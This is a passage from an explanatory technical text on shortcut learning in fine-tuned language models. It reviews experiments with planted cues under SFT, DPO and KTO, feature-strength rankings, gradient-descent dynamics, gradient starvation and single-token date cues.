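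The training settings were also likely to change the model more under SFT. Shuieh and colleagues ran SFT over the data three times, but KTO and DPO only once. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was four times as high for SFT as for KTO and nearly seven times as high as for DPO. KTO and DPO may therefore have seemed robust partly because their training was gentler. A fairer comparison would train a model with each method until the models had changed by a similar amount, or had learned the intended task equally well.

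On questions about passages, the gap is reversed, and it is also present from the start. With 10% planted words, SFT scored 46.6% and KTO 31.1%. SFT may have taught the models to answer with short excerpts, as QuAC requires, while the other methods left their usual style mostly intact. This is harder to check against untuned models, because the QuAC scores that NVIDIA reproduces are for versions that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, and they measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. SFT lost its advantage on passages with the worst flaw in the data, 90% "no answer", where it scored 10.8%, compared with 28.4% for DPO.

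### Accuracy cannot detect every shortcut

A model can pick up a planted word without losing accuracy. For example, if SFT teaches a model to put the word *number* in every solution, its score stays the same as long as its calculations are still correct. The steady scores therefore show that planted words did little harm to accuracy, but not that the models ignored them.

One way to find out is to count how often the planted word appears in the model's answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) does this for the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appears in solutions to some mathematics problems in the SFT data of Tülu 3, an openly documented language model. The experimenters trained models on mixes of solutions with the phrase and similar solutions with it deleted, varying the number of each, then counted how often the phrase appeared in answers to two-part problems. Models that never saw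 the phrase in fine-tuning never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. In the other models, its frequency depended on the mix of solutions with and without it. Shuieh and colleagues could have counted *number*, *in* and needless dates in the same way.

A shortcut may also affect which answer the model gives, and a reversed-cue test is better suited to measuring that. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset designed for such a test. Its 4,038 training examples are restaurant reviews chosen so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. The reviews that break this link, such as a complaint about a restaurant with a pleasant ambiance, form a separate test set of 4,279 cases. A model that judges reviews by whether they mention the ambiance would get these wrong.

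Shuieh and colleagues report no such test, though for some patterns they could have run one by splitting their existing test questions. For the passages with late answers, they could have separately scored questions whose answers lie in the first 30% of the passage. A model that had learned to look only at the later part would fail mainly on those. In arithmetic, they could have separated problems with answers from 1 to 5 from the rest. The model trained by SFT on 90% small answers solved 64.3% of the arithmetic problems overall, which suggests that it did not give only small numbers, unless most of the test answers were also small.

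The remaining 10% of each dataset may also have limited the effect of the patterns. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained models such as BERT resist shortcuts largely by generalising from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. In SFT, a correct solution without the planted word is enough to show that the word is optional, and a tenth of the solutions in the 90% version lacked the word. The result might be quite different if every solution contained it.

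More recent theory also counts against treating DPO as generally robust. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), citing work by Moya and colleagues, explains that DPO can rely on a cue no matter how many preference pairs the developer collects, if they all come from the same source. If the chosen answers contain a date more often than the rejected ones, the date helps predict which answer is chosen, and more pairs with the same imbalance don't change that. DPO's steady accuracy in the date dataset is compatible with this, because the model could have come to favour dates and still found the right sentence in the passage about as often as before.

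### Problems with the sorting

The comparison of the two faults depends on how one classifies the datasets, and the dataset with late answers affects it most. Shuieh and colleagues class that dataset as feature ambiguity, and it is the only one of their six ambiguity datasets in which SFT clearly lost accuracy, by 11.9 points. But it could equally count as narrowness, which would leave no ambiguity dataset with a clear loss.

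The pattern is also weaker than it sounds. If answers were spread evenly over the passages, 70% of them would fall in the last 70% of the text without any intervention. With that spread, if Shuieh and colleagues imposed the pattern on 10% of the examples and left the rest alone, about 73% of all answers would fall there, compared with 97% if they imposed it on 90%. If they instead placed all the remaining answers in the first 30%, the shares would be 10% and 90%, and the 10% version would have a strong pattern in the opposite direction.

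Choi and colleagues found that early questions in QuAC's conversations mostly had answers near the beginning of the section, while the answers to later questions tended to be towards the end. Many later questions also refer to something said before, such as "How has he changed?" after a discussion of one cartoon. The one passage example that Shuieh and colleagues print has a single question, without the earlier conversation. If they selected existing questions with late answers, the training data may contain many questions that are harder to understand on their own. That could lower SFT's accuracy even if the models learned nothing about position.

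A more serious problem is that the "no answer" dataset trains the model on wrong answers as well as on a narrow range of answers, because "no answer" is wrong whenever the passage does answer the question. A developer could separate these effects by using only questions that have no answer, which make up 20.2% of QuAC, or about 17,000 of its training questions. Every training answer would then be correct, so if the model still refused answerable questions, the cause would be narrow data. In the experiment as it stands, the drop from 46.5% to 10.8% may mostly show that SFT reproduces the wrong answers in its training data.

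Even the dates are sometimes needed. In the printed example, the passage is about the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez, and the question is when he made his debut in a world championship. The chosen answer gives the date, 13 April 2008, while the rejected answer is an unrelated sentence, without a date, about his being the youngest Spanish rider to reach a pole position or podium. A "when" question requires a date, so the date belongs to the intended feature here. If many training pairs are like this one, the dataset contains too many questions about dates, which is a kind of narrowness, and does little to train the model to add dates elsewhere.

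The arithmetic problems with small answers contain other differences too. The rejected answer in the baseball-card problem is unfinished, so a model trained with DPO or KTO could learn to prefer finished calculations, which is useful on any problem. The instruction to divide by 20 also fully accounts for the small answer, so a model can produce it by following the instruction, without learning that answers are small.

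None of this explains why SFT improved. A language model may have written the altered solutions. That would be consistent with the baseball-card problem, where the chosen and rejected answers share several sentences word for word. The 90% version would then contain more text that resembles Llama's own writing, and training on it might do less damage, as Xie and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B. Nobody has tested this explanation on these datasets.

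These choices matter because there are so few datasets for each fault. On average, going from 10% to 90% lowered SFT's accuracy by 10.3 points in the three narrowness datasets and by 1.3 points in the six ambiguity datasets. Without the "no answer" dataset, the narrowness average becomes a gain of 2.5 points. The experiment therefore can't rank the two faults. It supports only the conclusions that more planted words or dates need not lower accuracy, and that filling the data with one mostly wrong answer can ruin a model under SFT. Ranking the faults would require an ambiguous and a narrow version of the same questions, both with correct answers, and an unaltered version for comparison.

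## Which of two equally predictive features a model learns

If a cue accompanies the intended feature in every training example, without the exceptions in Shuieh and colleagues' data, both features predict the answers perfectly. Which one the model learns then depends on the model and how the developer trains it.

### The two-by-two design

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells computer code from ordinary prose. By accident, all the code in the training data is in Spanish, for instance in its comments and variable names, and all the prose is in English. There are four possible kinds of passage, but the training data contains only two of them:

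| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, label X | Test |
| Prose | Test | Training, label Y |

Suppose the training data contains only Spanish code, labeled X, and English prose, labeled Y. Testing the model on English code and Spanish prose shows which feature it learned. A model that goes by content labels English code X and Spanish prose Y, while a model that goes by language gives the opposite answers. The test needs both kinds because a model that always answers X would seem to follow content on English code and language on Spanish prose. Averaging the two results cancels out this bias.

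A series of experiments in 2026 applied the design to 37 features of text, including surface properties such as capital letters, style such as hedging, and content such as harmful advice or lies. These features formed 663 workable pairs. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on each pair in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 comparisons.

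Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right two features. Both classes covered the same topics, so topic didn't predict the label. The prompt asked whether a passage belonged to category X or Y without explaining the categories. The fine-tuned model, trained on Spanish code and English prose, learned to classify passages by language.

### One strength score per feature

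The experimenters measured each outcome in log-odds. A value of 0 means even odds, and each further unit, called a nat, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Let $D_{AB}$ be the average log-odds, over the two test cells, that the model follows feature $A$ and not feature $B$. They found that one number per feature, its strength $S$, was enough to approximate the results:

$$D_{AB}\approx S_A-S_B.$$

Chess ratings work the same way, since each player has one number and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of their game. To test the scores, the experimenters left out one pair at a time, computed the scores from the remaining pairs and predicted which feature would win in the missing one. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs. The results were also consistent with a single ranking, because when $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, $A$ beat $C$ 98.4% of the time. Differences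 in passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, so the ranking is not a side effect of length.

The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits (*l33t* for *leet*). Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data contrasted emotional lies with unemotional true statements. A test passage stated in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides and that the Earth stops rotating at low tide. Every sentence in it was false, but the model classed it with the unemotional true passages, at odds of about 270 to 1.

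In a follow-up, the experimenters made the losing feature as blatant as they could. On average, this moved the fine-tuned model 3.7 nats towards that feature. It reversed 58% of the near-ties, but the clear wins had margins of 10 to 30 nats, and most were not reversed. A developer who trains a lie detector on lies that also differ from the honest examples in tone could therefore get a tone detector, even if the lies are obvious.

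The scores are less useful when two features are about equally strong. In about 40% of the training runs on such pairs, the model gave the same label to almost every passage, and repeating a run sometimes changed which feature the model learned. The ranking also carried over poorly to a test with six correlated features instead of two, and real training data may well contain that many.

### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

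The model usually learned the same feature whichever way the developer paired the values, as a single score per feature implies, but there were exceptions. It classified by mood after training on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but by confidence after training on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model learned when the two features were sycophancy and hedging, or sycophancy and remarks in parentheses.

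In most of these cases, the two features were correlated in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Other correlated pairs showed no such effect, and the experimenters found no conclusive explanation. A developer who knows which two features are confounded should therefore run the test with the same two features, paired as they are in the real data.

People designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems wrote and ran most of the code, which nobody reviewed in detail. The experimenters thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worried most about the generated passages, because if Claude Haiku 4.5 writes obvious Spanish but subtle sycophancy, the scores partly measure how obvious it made each feature. The follow-up with blatant features suggests that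 this explains some of the differences in strength, but not the largest ones.

### Why the larger feature wins in a linear model

The earlier two-weight model shows how a training procedure can favour one of two perfect predictors. As before, the intended feature $c$ is 1 or −1, the correct output is $c$, and the cue $s$ equals $c$ in every training example. This time the cue reaches the model at twice the size of the intended feature:

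$$\hat{y}=w_c\,c+w_s\,(2s).$$

In training, the output is $(w_c+2w_s)\,c$, so any weights with $w_c+2w_s=1$ fit perfectly. The intended rule, (1, 0), is one of them.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, it never reaches the intended rule. With the squared error $\tfrac12(1-w_c-2w_s)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 times the remaining error, $1-w_c-2w_s$, to $w_c$ and twice that to $w_s$. The cue's weight grows twice as fast because its input is twice as large.

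| Step | $w_c$ | $w_s$ | Output in training, $c=1$, $s=1$ | Output on a reversed example, $c=1$, $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 | −0.525 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |

The final model is right on every training example, but its output has the wrong sign on every reversed example. The cue contributes $0.4\times2=0.8$ to the output and the intended feature only 0.2, so doubling the size of the cue has quadrupled its influence relative to the intended feature.

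The weights (0.2, 0.4) have the smallest sum of squares of all the perfect solutions, at 0.2, compared with 1 for the intended rule (1, 0) and 0.25 for the pure shortcut (0, 0.5). Training reaches this solution because every step changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 2, which keeps them on a straight line from zero. That line meets the set of perfect solutions at the point closest to zero. A larger feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output, so using it adds less to the sum of squares.

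If the cue has size $a$, the output on a reversed example with $c=1$ is

$$\frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2}.$$

This is 0, a tie, at $a=1$ and negative for any larger $a$, so even a cue 10% larger than the intended feature makes the model wrong on every reversed example.

The result also depends on the initial weights. If earlier training has set them to (0.8, 0), the remaining error is 0.2 and gradient descent ends at (0.84, 0.08). The output on the reversed example is then 0.68, which has the right sign even though the cue is still twice as large as the intended feature. Pretraining could therefore protect a model in two ways, by making the intended feature larger or by giving it more weight before fine-tuning starts.

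A language model is far from linear, but this example is close to a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. The 2026 experiments trained probes on the same 37 features, and the winner was usually the feature that changed the average activations more. If each feature adds its own fixed amount to the activations, the margin depends on the difference between their squared sizes, as it does above, and reversing the correlation does not change the winner. In the experiments, reversals changed the winner almost only in fine-tuning, which alters the activations themselves. A feature's size in the activations also predicted the fine-tuning results less well than the probe results. Its rank correlation with strength was 0.63 when averaged over the passage and 0.85 at the point where the model gives its answer.

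### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's predictivity and its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. Under perfect ambiguity, both features have a predictivity of 100%, so they can differ only in availability.

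To vary a cue's size and reliability independently, researchers generated artificial data that also contained an intended feature, which was right 90% of the time. They trained small networks on 3,200 examples and compared each with the statistically best classifier, which uses the cue only as much as its reliability warrants. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the cue was 64 times as large as the intended feature, the networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, even if it was right only 85% of the time. This overreliance was greater in deeper networks.

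They also derived an approximate rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Let $a$ be the size of a feature and $\mu$ the distance of each class from the midpoint between them, which is larger for more predictive features. The network is more sensitive to the cue than to the intended feature when

$$a_s\,\mu_s>a_c\,\mu_c.$$

If the two features are equally predictive, the model always relies more on the larger one. If the intended feature is 90% predictive ($\mu$ of about 1.28) and the cue is 85% predictive ($\mu$ of about 1.04), the model would rely more on the cue once it was about 1.24 times as large as the intended feature. This threshold is rough because the derivation assumes that examples vary little around their class average.

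Hermann and colleagues also report that linear networks are nearly unbiased. This is consistent with the two-weight example because the two features sometimes disagreed in their experiments, so the data determined the best weights, and a linear network could compensate for a cue twice as large by halving its weight. Under perfect ambiguity, the data don't require that adjustment. They also prove that a linear network is unbiased, but in a narrower sense. When they rescale the features while holding the learned function fixed, all the predictions change by the same factor, which doesn't affect their measure. The function they derive for a linear network still gives the larger feature more weight, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 for features of sizes 1 and 2.

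Availability also affects which features image models learn. When a network could classify pictures by the colour of either a circle or a square, it relied more on the colour of the larger shape. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings. Availability and predictiveness are hard to separate in practice, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the correct label.

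Training tends to produce rules based on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label equally well, a tendency many researchers call simplicity bias. For a pretrained language model, however, a feature is simple if it is easy to read from the model's activations, whether or not it is easy to describe. For example, a word's meaning is hard to compute from its letters but may be easy to read from the activations of a model that has processed billions of sentences.

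Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how easily a feature can be extracted from a model's representations. They trained a classifier to detect the feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the feature's labels with the classifier's help. The sooner the classifier becomes accurate, the fewer bits this takes. In a test with number sequences, the labels for whether a sequence contained a 1 took about 290 bits, while the labels for whether its first and last numbers were equal took almost 400,000.

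They then built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, each with a grammatical rule as the intended feature and a cue such as sentence length or a particular word. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the less evidence against the cue a model needed before it followed the rule. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another early language model. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, T5 followed it even if the two occurred together in every training example, so perfect ambiguity does not always produce a shortcut. Both models are now old, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that ease of extraction was the cause. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same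 tendency in reinforcement learning.

A more recent experiment suggests that ease of extraction is not the whole explanation. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. One version of the data put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, while another began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Probes could easily read the speaker label from the activations, yet removing it from the test data lowered accuracy less than removing the capitalization cue did. When the cue was in 99% of the training data, Llama's accuracy fell by 51 points without the capitalization cue and 30 without the speaker labels. Gemma's fell by 39 and 15 points.

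Singh attributes the difference to how closely the directions that represent the cue and the sentiment in the model's activations align. The two directions partly aligned for capitals, with a similarity of 0.28 in Llama on a scale from 0 to 1, but the similarity was under 0.01 for speaker labels. Alignment can't be the full explanation, because Llama lost twice as many points from the speaker labels as from a shared-words cue in MultiNLI, even though alignment was higher for shared words.

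Another difference between the two tests probably exaggerates the contrast. The original review sentences are all in lower case, so a model that had learned the capitals cue would classify every test sentence as positive and score about 50%. Llama scored 49.0%. In the test for the speaker-label cue, the labels were missing, so the cue didn't favor either answer.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that surprise also influences which feature a model learns. Under the assumptions of their theory, a property that the pretrained model gave a low probability of accompanying the task produces larger weight changes in fine-tuning than the task itself. This could matter most when the model learns to write whole answers, because training then makes the surprising style or persona more probable along with the rest of the text.

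### What pretraining adds

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how the amount of pretraining affects the choice between features. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 perfectly ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features.

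In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in *-ing* and had *the* before *a*. The negative sentences had neither property. The test sentences reversed the order of *the* and *a*, and the score ranged from 1 for a model that always followed the grammatical feature (the verb form) to −1 for one that always followed the surface feature (the word order).

A model can only follow a feature it can detect, so Warstadt and colleagues first tested detection by fine-tuning the models on each feature alone. Most did almost perfectly, including many with little pretraining. But on the ambiguous tasks, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the published RoBERTa often followed the grammatical feature, and even it followed the surface feature much of the time. The models needed far more pretraining before they tended to use grammatical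 features than they needed to recognise them.

This fits what Lovering and colleagues found. Perfect accuracy on a feature alone shows that a model can extract that feature, but the competing cue may still be easier to extract. More pretraining may gradually close that gap. The published RoBERTa usually followed the grammatical feature and ignored whether *the* was present, even when its presence matched the label perfectly.

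The results also show that how simple a feature seems to a person is a poor guide to whether a model will learn it. Counting words is easy for a person, but most of the models relied on grammar rather than sentence length. They relied heavily on whether the sentence was in title case, with each word capitalized.

RoBERTa is small by current standards and was pretrained on far less data than recent models, but the test has remained in use. The *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to pretrain models on limited text, describes using the test as one of the hidden evaluations.

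Later stages of training can also change which feature a model tends to rely on. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 by putting ambiguous examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning on them. On MultiNLI, the original version tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, while the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions tended to rely on whether one sentence followed from the other. That training may have included similar tasks, so the improvement might not extend to unfamiliar ones. Both versions relied on sentiment when the alternative was a surface feature such as length.

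### Whether larger models rely less on surface features

Much of the evidence that larger models are more prone to shortcuts comes from studies of examples in prompts. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models were more likely to exploit a cue in the prompt's examples, and that one appearance of the cue could be enough. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie and Lyzhov (2023) collected 11 datasets on which larger models did worse, and identified correct but misleading examples in the prompt as one cause.

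One such task, hindsight neglect, is perfectly ambiguous. The model must say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the possible gains and losses. In the prompt's examples, the good bets all won and the bad ones all lost, so the outcome predicts the answer as well as the odds do. The test question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that small models answered at about chance, but accuracy fell below chance in models trained with around $10^{22}$ operations. The larger models had become good enough to find a pattern in the examples, but they followed the outcome instead of the odds. That amount of training is small today, and McKenzie and Lyzhov note that some trends of this kind later reversed.

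Some evidence favours larger models. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested robustness to irrelevant features of the documents supplied with a question, such as their format. Qwen2.5 models generally became more robust as they grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but even the largest remained sensitive to these features. Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less robust than DeepSeek-V3, the model it is built on.

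The strength scores provide one of the few direct tests of how model size affects fine-tuning under perfect ambiguity. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking from Qwen3-1.7B correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from Qwen3-8B and at 0.82 with the ranking from Qwen3-32B, which is nearly 20 times as large as the 1.7B model. Size changed the order somewhat, but most strong features stayed strong. In the newer Qwen3.6-27B, lying, sycophancy and the other safety-related features all became stronger competitors, with a large gain for harmful advice and smaller gains for the rest.

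Size appears to help less in ordinary fine-tuning. The three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, share the same SFT data. *Chunky Post-Training* tested them for several accidental patterns in that data, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, or using a particular format for mathematics solutions when the question includes a character's backstory. All three models had learned the patterns, the smallest most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. In the experiment by Shuieh and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter model had no consistent advantage either. After SFT on 90% three-word answers, it scored 31.4%, slightly below the two smaller models.

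These results are compatible if larger models are better at extracting both intended features and cues. A larger model would then rely less on a cue only if its extraction of the intended feature improved more. That seems to have happened for harmful advice in Qwen3.6-27B, but for an arbitrary formatting habit in the training data, there may be no alternative feature that the model learns better.

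Because models of different sizes are similar in this respect, a developer can test ambiguous data on a small model first. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found something similar for broader behaviour. They trained models of 9 and 120 billion parameters to show one of 24 traits, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured how the other traits changed. The changes after SFT in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in the others. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the traits but not the results, correlated at only about 0.35 with the actual changes.

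## How much correlation it takes, and what happens during training

Real datasets often contain a few counterexamples, as MultiNLI does for the shared-words rule. In principle, even one counterexample can rule out a shortcut, as it did in the two-weight model. But developers train for a limited time, and a model may learn the shortcut long before it learns anything from the counterexamples.

### Two speeds of learning

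The two-weight model, $\hat{y}=w_c\,c+w_s\,s$, also applies here, with an intended feature $c$ and a cue $s$ of the same size. This time, $s$ differs from $c$ in 1% of the training examples, so only the intended rule, with weights (1, 0), fits all of them.

With squared error, the speed of learning depends on how the two inputs vary together. The averages of $c^2$ and $s^2$ are both 1, and the average of $c\,s$ is $0.99\times1+0.01\times(-1)=0.98$. These averages form a matrix that treats two directions in a special way:

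$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.98\\ 0.98 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=1.98\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.98\\ 0.98 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}=0.02\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are eigenvectors of the matrix, with eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02. Gradient descent reduces the error along each direction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Moving along (1, 1) raises both weights, which helps wherever the cue and the intended feature agree. Moving along (1, −1) raises the intended feature's weight and lowers the cue's, which changes the output only on counterexamples. The model therefore learns what the two features share 99 times as fast as it learns to separate them.

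For $c=1$, the output is $w_c+w_s$ on an ordinary example and $w_c-w_s$ on a counterexample, and the target is 1 for both. If the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, each step removes 19.8% of the remaining error on ordinary examples but only 0.2% on counterexamples. After 21 steps, the weights are about 0.52 and 0.47, so the output is 0.99 on ordinary examples and 0.04 on counterexamples. The model needs more than 2,000 further steps to stop relying on the cue.

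| Share of counterexamples | Eigenvalues | Steps to reach 0.99 on ordinary examples | Steps to reach 0.99 on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 and 0.2 | 24 | 228 |
| 1% | 1.98 and 0.02 | 21 | 2,301 |
| 0.1% | 1.998 and 0.002 | 21 | 23,024 |
| None | 2 and 0 | 21 | Never |

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help here, because the averages depend on the share of counterexamples and not on their number.

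When the cue and the intended feature are equally large, the output on counterexamples is too small but has the right sign. If the cue is twice as large, the sign is wrong from the first step. It stays wrong for nearly 150 steps when 1% of examples are counterexamples, or nearly 1,500 when 0.1% are. In the 1% case, held-out accuracy stays at 99% during that time, so a developer who stops training when accuracy levels off would keep the shortcut.

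*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the same decomposition to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Close to a solution, the gradient in each direction is the eigenvalue times the remaining error, so directions with large eigenvalues dominate the updates. The paper assumes that these directions represent surface patterns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a similar order of learning in an image network trained on Colored MNIST, which quickly learned to use colour before digit shape became dominant.

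### Gradient starvation

In the linear model with squared error, learning from counterexamples is slow, but the cue doesn't make it any slower over time. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy instead, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer. When there are two possible answers, let the margin $m$ be the log-odds the model gives to the right one. The loss and the strength of the example's pull on the weights are

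$$\log(1+e^{-m})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The pull equals the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 for an undecided model but only 0.018 once the cue has raised the margin to 4. The model then learns almost nothing about the intended feature from that example, even though the feature is present in it.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used the name gradient starvation for this effect when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined it more strictly, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the fully trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified setting with two coupled features of unequal strength, a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, and a penalty on large weights.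 Starvation can therefore affect the final model as well as the order in which it learns features.

In one experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network could separate them almost entirely by horizontal position, and it ignored vertical position. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting restored the curved boundary. The researchers acknowledge that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is also reliable in the test data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker, accidental patterns.

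*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) extends the argument to SFT. Common words and phrases far outnumber the tokens that carry an answer's substance, so most of the training may go to them before the model learns the rarer ones.

Counterexamples are less prone to starvation because the cue gives them a negative margin. At a margin of −4, an example pulls with a strength of 0.982, close to the maximum of 1. Suppose that 1% of examples are counterexamples and the model relies only on the cue. Once it predicts the label the cue indicates with 99% confidence, each ordinary example pulls with a strength of 0.01 and each counterexample with 0.99. The cue's weight stops growing because the total upward pull on it, $0.99\times0.01$, equals the total downward pull, $0.01\times0.99$. Both groups still push the intended feature's weight up, but with a combined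 strength of 0.0198, compared with 0.5 at the start. The model can still learn the intended feature, but much more slowly than it could have without the cue.

### A proof for a nonlinear network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a network that has to learn its own features can prioritize a cue over the true rule. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which matches the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random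 batch of examples.

The proof covers very rare counterexamples, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. An earlier result established how long such a network needs to learn XOR without the cue. The proof shows that after roughly that much training with the cue, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples. Every batch contains fresh examples, so memorisation can't explain the failure.

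Weights on the cue and on the XOR combination both grow exponentially at first, but the cue gets a head start of about a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Once the cue dominates, the network has little error left on ordinary examples. The cue also interferes with the XOR computation, which needs hidden units that switch on or off depending on the first two numbers. A large weight on the third number almost entirely determines the switching.

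If the share of counterexamples stays fixed as the inputs get longer, the XOR rule may eventually catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with simulations and a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit, not a full proof. In the calculation, the XOR weight overtakes the cue's weight at about

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

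Here, $w_0$ is the XOR weight at the start of this stage, and $\gamma^*$ is the margin at which the pulls on the cue's weight cancel, as in the 99% example above. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If $w_0=0.01$, the crossing comes at a time of about 13 with 10% counterexamples, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%. The delay grows a little more slowly than in the linear model, where a tenth as many counterexamples meant ten times as many steps.

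In the simulations, with enough counterexamples, some hidden units learned XOR, the correct rule, after about 500 steps, while others continued to respond to the shortcut cue.

### A single token as a cue

Text copied from websites or records can contain leftover dates and formatting tags, which may by chance occur mostly in one class. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how small such a cue can be. They inserted one date at a random place in every training text of one class, fine-tuned a model with LoRA at rank 64, and then put a date in all 25,000 test texts.

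| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in the class 0 training texts | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in the class 1 training texts | 512 | 24,488 |

One token was enough to determine almost every prediction, regardless of the text's length or the date's random position. But the date was a perfect cue, as in the bottom row of the eigenvalue table, because no text of the other class contained an inserted date.

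The effect isn't limited to LoRA. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) trained all of a model's weights on film reviews in which every negative review, and no positive one, began with a marker. On a test in which the marker was equally common in both classes, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from about 87% to about 51%, replacing a skill the model already had with the shortcut.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also ran versions in which only some texts of the chosen class contained dates. A date still always indicated that class, but the model needed another way to classify texts without dates. They measured reliance on dates as the difference between the model's accuracy on test texts with dates in the same class as in training and its accuracy on texts without dates.

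The effect of LoRA's rank on this gap depended on how many dates each affected text contained. When half of the texts in the chosen class contained a single date, the gap grew with rank in the smallest model tested (22 million parameters). When dates made up 10% of each affected text, higher ranks usually reduced the gap. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest that a low rank limits how much of a weak cue the model can memorise, while a high rank leaves room to learn other features when the cue is strong.

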